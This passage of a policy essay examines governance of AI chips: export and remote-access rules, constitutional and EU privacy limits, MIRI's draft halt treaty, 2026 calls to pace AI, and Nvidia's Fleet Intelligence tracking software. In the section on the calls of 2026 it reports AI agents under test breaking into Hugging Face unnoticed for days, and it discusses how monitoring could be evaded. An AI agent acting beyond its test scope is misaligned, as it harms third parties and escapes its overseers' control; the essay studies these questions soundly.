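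The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a location check that Nvidia ran entirely for its own reasons would not be a Fourth Amendment search. A voluntary check that officials had promoted might be one, however. In a 1989 case about railway workers, the Supreme Court treated companies' drug tests as government searches even where federal rules merely authorised them, because the government had actively encouraged the testing. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable, so a chip owner who relied on the case would still have to show that the location check was unreasonable.

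### Identifying who rents computing power

Officials have also tried to learn from cloud companies who is using the chips they rent out. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. They would have had to ask every customer, including Americans, to find out which ones were foreign.

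The proposal was based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021 and on Biden's order of October 2023. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Trump's 2021 order remained in effect, but Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule since.

Commerce approached the subject again through export controls. In May 2025 it advised suppliers to treat cloud training for companies based in China as a warning sign of possible work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). On 16 November 2026 it released a rule on remote access that goes much further, because it also covers ordinary commercial work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access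 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A supplier that wants to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre must ask about the data centre's customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.
2. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give companies based in China, or in another country on an American arms-embargo list, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. Companies with a parent based there count too.
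3. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, Commerce treats this as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.
4. If the data centre later starts serving such customers above the threshold, it needs a licence of its own, even for chips it already has.

The unit, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750. A data centre that rented 400 H100s to a Chinese company would be below the limit, but the total would exceed it if a linked data centre supplied the same company with another 400.

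WilmerHale, a law firm, calls the threshold notably low. At the 30 per cent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed, 750 H100s would need about 14 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers far more than the training of leading models. But its stated purpose is to stop companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. A high threshold would let them spread their work among several unconnected data centres.

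The ownership questions do not require anyone to read a customer's data, but other parts of the rule come closer to that. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a company from a listed country. A data centre may therefore have to ask even an eligible customer whom its models are for. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, so someone has to be able to tell that the chips are doing nothing else.

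Commerce, the agency at the centre of American plans for chip controls, may lack the legal power for parts of the rule. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but WilmerHale points out that Congress had not passed the bill when Commerce issued the rule. A company could challenge the rule in court on these grounds, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies.

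### People outside the Constitution's reach

The remote-access rule mainly affects companies abroad, which have little claim to the American rights discussed so far. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American supplier can bring a constitutional case over its own speech or records, but a Malaysian neocloud that has to question its customers generally cannot, nor can a customer that refuses to answer.

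The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce sees an elevated risk of smuggling. A Brazilian university would have to wait for its supplier to get a licence, but an American company building a data centre in the same city would not, as long as the supplier sent Commerce monthly reports naming the parties, products and quantities. Foreign companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but after that they would probably have to rely on their own governments to object.

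Supporters can fairly reply that every country decides which technology to sell abroad, and that nobody has a right to another country's chips. The rule's threshold also limits it to large companies, not individual users. But once a foreign owner has bought a chip, continued American control over its use is harder to defend as a mere refusal to sell. Under the rule, an owner who bought chips years ago can still need the US government's permission to take on a new customer.

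### European law

European Union law protects information held by companies more strongly than American law does. It has no general third-party doctrine, and its data-protection law, the GDPR, covers people in the EU whatever their nationality. The GDPR applies only to personal data, which would include a named shareholder or a log linked to an individual user, but often not a chip's serial number and approximate location. A data centre in Frankfurt that passed the names of its customers' owners to an American supplier would need a lawful basis, and an American regulation alone does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR.

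The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires proportionality, which means that a law limiting a right must pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than strictly necessary. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records about practically everyone's communications, even though the aim was to fight serious crime and the companies, rather than the government, kept the records. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' owners to the general public. Authorities could still consult the registers, so the court might uphold a law that let a regulator check ownership without publishing it.

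A law that made every AI chip keep a detailed log of its users' work would probably fail this test, while a check that a data centre's chips were still in the right country would probably pass. Governments have more room on national security, since the Court accepted in 2020 that they may order general retention of communications records for a limited time when they face a serious and genuine threat. A kill switch that collected no personal data would raise few problems under the GDPR, so a chip owner challenging it would have to rely on the Charter's protection of property, business and scientific research.

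## Calls to slow AI development and how far monitoring would reach, 2025 to 2026

Courts in America and Europe let governments limit civil liberties more when a danger is grave. How much monitoring of AI chips governments could justify therefore depends partly on how bad the worst outcome might be, and some researchers think it could be human extinction. These researchers want governments to halt the most advanced AI development, which would take much more monitoring than catching chip smugglers does.

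### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for mass monitoring comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions cannot be undone. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. In that case, he thinks, many cities would be destroyed, and surviving governments would resort to informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

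His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The argument depends on three features of the present world:

1. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
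2. States have no reliable way to solve problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to step in before they acted. To show what that might take, he describes a society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. On this argument, a country that monitored its citizens too loosely would endanger everyone else, so no country could be allowed to opt out, even if its constitution protected privacy.

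Bostrom does not say that governments should build such a system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He deliberately leaves others to weigh these dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the risks of relying too much on governance.

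How far AI monitoring would have to reach depends largely on which of Bostrom's two examples AI resembles. Restricting materials works well for scarce ones like enriched uranium but fails for common ones like glass and batteries. Training a leading AI model currently takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments could monitor data centres without monitoring homes. If the same training could one day run on ordinary computers, governments would have to choose between accepting the danger and monitoring nearly everyone.

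### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a detailed plan for a halt in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, until researchers had shown they could build such a system safely.

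| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Training with more than 10²² and up to 10²⁴ operations | Developer reports code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
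| Chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, in one place or linked | Must be in a declared facility open to inspection |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) kept the three training thresholds. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order, a level that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and they accept that nobody can recall models whose weights are already public.

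The limit of 16 chips is meant to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes a secret run of the banned size impractical. The chip limit fits less well with the limit on further training of existing models, which 16 undeclared chips could reach in about 73 days at the same speed.

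Countries would have 120 days to locate larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because Scher and colleagues don't trust the security of current chips. They hope controls inside the chips will later allow fewer inspections and more kinds of use. These controls could include a kill switch to be used when the two governments cannot verify compliance.

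The draft also restricts research, which affects freedom more directly than its controls on chips do. Countries would have to stop work on more efficient training methods, on training spread over many small sites and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

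### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, and they respond to the charge that their own plan would enable authoritarianism. They concede that governments could abuse central control of AI chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

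This comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would be accepting definite restrictions to avoid a remote danger. The comparison also leaves out milder rules that might limit a company's power without a worldwide ban on research.

The treaty's design offers a better answer to the surveillance charge, because it would not monitor people who own a few chips. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable". Most people would therefore notice the treaty mainly because new AI models stopped improving. But AI researchers would face controls closer to those on nuclear scientists. Sastry and colleagues had considered chips attractive to regulate partly because governments could do so without tracking researchers, whereas the MIRI draft would regulate chips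 and also track researchers.

The draft treaty also gives the United States and China a great deal of discretion. They would be the only initial members of the council in charge, and each would have a veto. In an emergency, the treaty's technical director could immediately tighten the thresholds or widen the research restrictions for up to 30 days before needing the council's approval. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A researcher in Kenya would have no vote on any of this and, in the draft, no court to appeal to. On Pettit's view, this is domination even if both governments behave well.

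### The calls of 2026

In July 2026 a serious accident made the danger seem less speculative. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July.

The break-in is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its systems without noticing, but weaker evidence for controls in chips. A location check would have found nothing wrong, and a limit on training would not have applied, because the agents were taking a test. A kill switch is useful only after somebody notices the problem, and by then OpenAI could act itself. Better isolation and closer monitoring of the agents would have been more useful.

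The accident does support one of the MIRI draft's arguments for acting early. Scher and colleagues warn that once a finished model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which would require more invasive measures. Checking how people use a model means looking at what it is doing, which can include what people ask it.

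Two weeks after the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary and were not demanding one immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

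The companies have a reason to want outside help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among them that progress may have to slow, but that no company can do so alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. This is the second of Bostrom's three features, applied to companies. Each would need a way to verify that its rivals had slowed down too. The "technical tools" could be controls in chips, but the request would also cover better audits or ways to monitor data centres from outside.

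In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The first step relies on people for verification, and none of the three in itself requires a new function in a chip.

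On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. These talks don't require inspections or chip controls, though they could eventually produce an agreement that includes them.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, did ask for hardware controls. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends it and describes its main rules. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and software in the chips would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. Under the MIRI draft, the council could use its kill switch only if both governments agreed. If each government independently had a 10 per cent chance of abusing the power,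 the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 19 per cent under Plan A and 1 per cent under the MIRI draft. But under the MIRI draft, either government could also block a justified shutdown.

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and pass inspections, yet nobody calls the result a surveillance state. The comparison is fair for factories and data centres, but it is less reassuring about ordinary users. The post mentions that pharmacies also enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent for AI would be a record of who used it, but Plan A would forbid consumer AI services from keeping their users' data.

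### When the threshold has to fall

All these plans spare small users, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" think that AI may soon automate AI research, which could make that amount fall faster. The table is for a hypothetical dangerous capability that takes 10,000 H100s today, with training time held constant and chips at 2025 prices. The table's sixfold rate only illustrates faster progress.

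| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold fall | Cost of the chips | Chips needed, sixfold fall | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $313 million | 10,000 | $313 million |
| 1 | 3,333 | $104 million | 1,667 | $52 million |
| 2 | 1,111 | $35 million | 278 | $8.7 million |
| 3 | 370 | $12 million | 46 | $1.4 million |
| 4 | 123 | $3.9 million | 8 | $240,000 |

A rule for clusters of 10,000 chips would affect a few very large companies. To catch the same capability four years later, the regulator would have to include clusters of 123 chips at the threefold rate, which many start-ups and university laboratories could afford. At the sixfold rate, it would have to include clusters of eight, half the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. Even at the threefold rate, the capability would need fewer than 16 chips within six years.

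The purpose of the rule would stay the same, so this would not be function creep. Officials could act in good faith throughout and still end up inspecting small laboratories. A legislator who voted for the original rule because it covered only a few companies would have misjudged what it took to keep it working.

The MIRI draft would ban research that reduces the computing power needed for training. If the ban worked, the thresholds could stay where they were and home computers would never become dangerous. Computer owners' privacy would then depend on restricting what researchers may study and publish. The ban would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm.

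A legislature could instead let the rule lapse once it would have to cover small laboratories. An expiry date would protect freedom better than a promise of review, because officials would need a new vote to keep the rule. The rule would still have gained society several years, but it would end just as the capability became cheap enough for many more people to acquire. Letting it lapse therefore makes sense only if the danger has proved smaller than feared or society has found another defence.

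Raising the threshold would keep the rule limited to the largest companies. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations and review it periodically. This suits a rule meant to watch the most advanced models, but not one meant to prevent a particular danger, such as help with designing a pathogen. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years, and even the existing threshold would miss it.

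Sastry and colleagues suggest using large, controlled computers to prepare defences during the delay. For example, developers could use the most capable models to find and repair security flaws before criminals had models that could exploit them. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper than any defence, and attackers may have an advantage for a time even where defence eventually wins. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They are judging technologies that nobody has invented yet, but the need to defend against every catastrophic one is a good reason not to rely on this approach alone.

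Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of these devices were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider limiting it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. However, if training methods became three times as efficient each year, after four years today's leading model would take only between one device in 1,600 and one in 800. Plan A would also make companies publish their training methods, to keep power from concentrating in one company. This would spread the improvements that the MIRI draft would suppress.

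### Less intrusive ways to check

A regulator has other ways to find out what an AI company is doing, and most do not require new chip functions. These methods differ in what they can detect and whose affairs they expose.

| Means | What it can detect | What it can miss | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring and satellites | Data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller clusters; what the chips are computing | Data-centre operators |
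| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | Privately owned chips; work split among several providers | Customers, but not their data |
| Software that classifies workloads | Patterns typical of AI training | Training disguised as other work | Customers, including innocent ones |
| Inspectors on site | Undeclared chips and false declarations | Sites that nobody suspects | Operators, and customers if inspectors can see their data |
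| Audits and embedded evaluators | Unsafe practices and unreported incidents | Projects hidden from the evaluators | Company staff and trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment, even in small projects | Projects with few or loyal staff | The whistleblower and their colleagues |

Power monitoring reveals the least about individuals. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Power monitoring also fails at lower thresholds, because 123 chips need only about 86 kilowatts.

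Billing records are more informative, and cloud companies already keep them. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to add up a customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still spread the work over several companies, and the companies would have to share their records to prevent that.

Software can also recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and how hard the chips are working. Classifiers have done so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has tested them systematically against users who try to fool them. Even honest users would have some reason to worry about being wrongly flagged. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were large training runs. A classifier that missed 5 per cent of those runs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of all other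 jobs would find 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

Inspectors and auditors can investigate such alarms, but they may see much more than a chip would report. For training runs between its two main thresholds, the MIRI draft would give officials supervised access to all the training data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could include health and banking records, and propose logging access and forbidding inspectors to take data away. A sealed processor that output only yes or no would be less intrusive, if anyone could build one that both governments trusted.

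Audits would have been the most relevant of these methods to the Hugging Face break-in, because the question there was how a known company ran its own tests. They are much less useful against a company or government that hides a whole project. Whistleblowers can expose such a project, and the MIRI draft would protect them from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid them to speak, and offer them asylum. Relying on whistleblowers is less coercive than compulsory interviews because they choose to come forward. But a false or malicious report could lead to an inspection of people who had done nothing wrong.

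Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it can find. They do not rely on tracking through chip firmware for any size, but consider it somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, mainly against private owners, who could avoid it by refusing updates. They prefer satellites, sales records and inspections for large data centres. Satellites and power monitoring no longer help at around 100 chips, where domestic authorities would turn to compulsory registration, interviews, black-market monitoring and police officers posing as chip dealers. Lowering the threshold would therefore extend monitoring to more people and shift it from measuring buildings to investigating individuals.

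## Optional location software and how it became a condition of sale, December 2025 to December 2026

Officials need fewer investigations if the owners of AI chips volunteer evidence. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that could help owners do this by showing which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that a whole class of foreign customers would have to install it, although Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act. These twelve months are a good test of the claim that an optional mechanism does not reduce freedom.

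### The case for an extra option

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia owns ordinary AI chips, and a program comes out that can prove where they are. The neocloud can ignore the program and run its chips as before, or install it and, for the first time, show an American official that it has not resold them to China. The program gives a company with a clean record a new option and seems to take none away from anyone.

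The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why it is useful to be able to bind oneself. Companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company that could break its promises with impunity. An honest neocloud has a similar problem if officials cannot tell it from a smuggler, because they may refuse both.

The argument is strongest when applied to an idea in the RAND Corporation's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Gabriel Kulp and colleagues considered exempting chips from American export restrictions if they carried a hardware control. One of their two designs required the buyer to renew a licence. The other prevented a chip from connecting to chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster. Both are much more intrusive than a location check. But a foreign buyer who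 could not get an unrestricted chip would still be better off with the option of a restricted one, and an opponent who blocked the exemption in the name of freedom would leave that buyer with neither.

Nvidia relied on similar reasoning in 2025 when it distinguished hardware back doors from optional software that the user controls. It said its own diagnostic tools worked with the user's "knowledge and consent".

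Schelling's book also contains an example that points the other way. In a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can rely on buying their votes or threatening them. Suppose the law let each voter take home a receipt if they wanted one. An employer could then demand to see the receipt, and a voter who had declined it would have to explain why. Democracies therefore make secrecy compulsory. Whether an extra option helps people depends on what others do once they know it exists, and the main objections to optional chip controls all start from this point.

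### When silence looks suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how voluntary disclosure can spread until hardly any seller stays silent. Sellers with the best goods prove their quality. Buyers then think less of the sellers who haven't, so those with the next best goods gain by proving theirs too, and so on down the range of quality.

In a simple model, each neocloud has a score from 0 to 100 for how securely it keeps its chips, with equal numbers of neoclouds at every score. A supplier values a neocloud at its own score if it provides proof, and otherwise at the average score of all the neoclouds that don't. Providing proof carries a burden of *c* points on the same scale, which covers staff time and the exposure of business information.

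Before the tool exists, the supplier values every neocloud at 50. If *c* is 20, neoclouds scoring above 70 gain by proving their score, because they keep more than 50 after paying the cost. The average of the rest drops to 35, so those above 55 now gain by disclosing too. The average then drops to 27.5, so those above 47.5 also disclose, and the threshold eventually settles at 40. In general, if all neoclouds above a score *t* disclose, the rest average *t*/2. A neocloud at *t* does equally well either way when *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

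| | Cost of 20 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds that disclose | 60% | 90% |
| Value of a silent neocloud | 20 | 5 |
| Disclose and do better than before the tool existed | 30% | 45% |
| Disclose but do worse than before | 30% | 45% |
| Stay silent and do worse than before | 40% | 10% |

At a cost of 20, the tool makes 70 per cent of neoclouds worse off, even though installing it is optional. Nearly half of these losers chose to install it. A neocloud with a score of 60 pays 20 to prove its score and ends up with 40. That is less than the average of 50 it got at the start, but staying silent would now get it only 20. When the cost falls to 5, fewer neoclouds lose, but almost none stay silent.

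Supporters can answer that the model leaves out the purpose of the proof. Neoclouds with low scores did well at first only because the supplier confused them with careful ones, and a smuggler has no right to benefit from that mistake. The table also omits the public benefit of keeping chips away from smugglers. This answer is good if the score measures conduct, but weaker if the supplier also marks down a careful company for its nationality or for being near the Chinese border.

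Scott Peppet, a law professor, applied the theory to personal privacy in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Careful drivers, for example, may let an insurer record their driving in return for a lower premium. As more of them do so, the insurer has more reason to suspect everyone else of driving badly. Privacy law often relies on consent, but consent gives little protection here because each driver who agrees makes refusing more expensive for the next.

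In practice people are less suspicious than the theory assumes. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first earned more for a high guess and the second for an accurate one. Reporting cost nothing, so in theory every player with a number above 1 should have reported it. Many players with low numbers kept quiet, and they often earned more by doing so because the guessers tended to guess too high. Guessers who learned the true number after every round became more sceptical, and more players then reported their numbers.

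Officials who license AI chips probably resemble the more experienced guessers, because they deal with the same companies repeatedly and learn from smuggling cases. However, they seldom find out the truth about a company that nobody investigates. They also may not need to draw the inference themselves, because missing information about a data centre's customers counts as a warning sign under Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026.

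### Favours with conditions

A supplier or a government can reserve a benefit for those who accept the control, as RAND's exemption would have done, rather than wait for suspicion to spread. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what people would otherwise have had, as the philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969). A doctor's charge for treatment is therefore an offer, and a gangster's charge for leaving a shop alone is a threat.

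Events in Southeast Asia show how hard it can be to agree on a baseline for judging a tracking requirement. Shortly after Commerce issued the remote-access rule, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story republished by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A requirement to track chips was a new burden for a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur that had been buying them freely in October, but after the halt it could also be a way to start buying again.

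Richard Rudometkin, a vice-president of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, took the second view. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that his company would adopt Nvidia's software if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Rudometkin also complained that the new rules put honest, already vetted customers through more checks and risked "vilifying an entire region".

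Most people accept that benefits can come with conditions. An insurer may offer a discount for a burglar alarm, and Nvidia may choose its customers. But some conditions are easier to justify than others. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a condition on a building permit must serve the purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. The ruling concerns land, but its test would be sensible for chips too. Requiring proof of location passes that test, since the reason to withhold chips is that they might go to China. Requiring a year of data on how heavily each chip was used would need a separate justification.

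### From a spare function to a mandate

An optional function can also make a compulsory one cheaper. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives the example of street cameras. Once a city has paid for cameras to watch for crime, recording and analysing the pictures costs little more, so a proposal to do so that previously looked too expensive may win a majority.

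Suppose 40 of 100 legislators would require location checks even at a high price, 20 would require them only if they cost almost nothing, and 40 would never require them. A mandate fails 60 to 40 while the technology is expensive, but passes 60 to 40 once a manufacturer has developed it for other reasons, even though no legislator has changed their opinion of privacy.

The chip industry's trade association had doubted that tracking was feasible, but that position became harder to maintain once its best-known member was distributing a free tracking tool.

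Supporters can point to the V-chip in televisions, which parents can still leave unused. Critics would gain little by persuading Nvidia not to write the software, since a small team had made a location check work on an H100 within weeks. They could reasonably worry more about functions that take years to build into hardware. For example, if chips lacked the hardware to enforce an operating licence, a government that wanted to require one would have to wait for a new generation of chips, and opponents would have that time to argue against it.

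### When refusing becomes a decision

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked whether people always have reason to want more options. One reason they may not, he argued, is that a new option brings responsibility. Parents cannot be blamed for a child's genetic condition if they could not have known about it before birth, but once a test exists, others may hold them responsible for declining it and pressure them to take it.

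The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that a person given a new option can keep the status quo only by choosing it. Once location software existed, a neocloud that didn't use it was choosing not to prove where its chips were, and a bank or a journalist might ask why.

Expectations can also change for the better. People came to expect restaurants to accept hygiene inspections, and few diners regret it. If neoclouds came to expect one another to keep track of their chips, smugglers would find it harder to hide them. Norms can also move towards privacy. Only specialists used to encrypt private messages, and WhatsApp now does it by default for everyone. A norm leaves more room for exceptions than a law, because a company with a good reason for refusing can explain itself to each customer, but the company has nowhere to appeal if nobody accepts the explanation.

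### What Nvidia's software collects

Reuters reported in December 2025, in a story carried by Hong Kong's *The Standard*, that Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately. The software would estimate which country a chip was in by timing messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The next day Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data centres find overheating, faulty or idle chips. The announcement mentioned grouping machines by location but not smuggling. Nvidia also said that neither it nor anyone else could remotely disable its chips through a feature in them, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*.

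Nvidia made the service generally available on 11 May 2026, free of charge, under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. Outsiders can inspect the agent's source code, and Nvidia says the agent reads data without changing anything on the server.

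Besides location, the agent records each GPU's power draw, temperature, speed, memory use and workload, as well as the server's processor, disk and network activity (Nvidia, 2026). By default the service keeps its data for 365 days, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, though customers can change this period.

This is the same kind of information that workload classifiers use to recognise AI training, though it does not include the content of prompts or files. Unlike a simple location check, a year of these records could therefore show roughly when a neocloud's customers were training models, and a company that rents a whole cluster would be easy to identify.

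The evidence of location is harder to assess. In the dashboard, the customer assigns machines to "compute zones" such as a data centre or a country, and a dishonest customer could presumably choose the wrong zone. The service also has its own location fields, listed in the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, but Nvidia's guide does not explain how the service fills them in or whether it uses the timing method from the 2025 report. When Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers, it did not specify how auditors would verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

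Fleet Intelligence is better at establishing identity. Once a day, or on request, the agent can collect an attestation from a chip and send it to another Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that American prosecutors in a smuggling case accuse the defendants of using replica servers to fool inspectors. Attestation could stop this trick, because a replica has no secret key from Nvidia and cannot sign anything. In May, however, Fleet Intelligence supported attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It could monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but could not verify their identity in this way.

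### Who sees the data

The customer sees everything on the dashboard and can download a report. Accounts differ on what Nvidia sees. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from early November, states that customers did not by default have to share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesman had said earlier that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly. But Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that Nvidia could see whether its chips appeared where they were not allowed.

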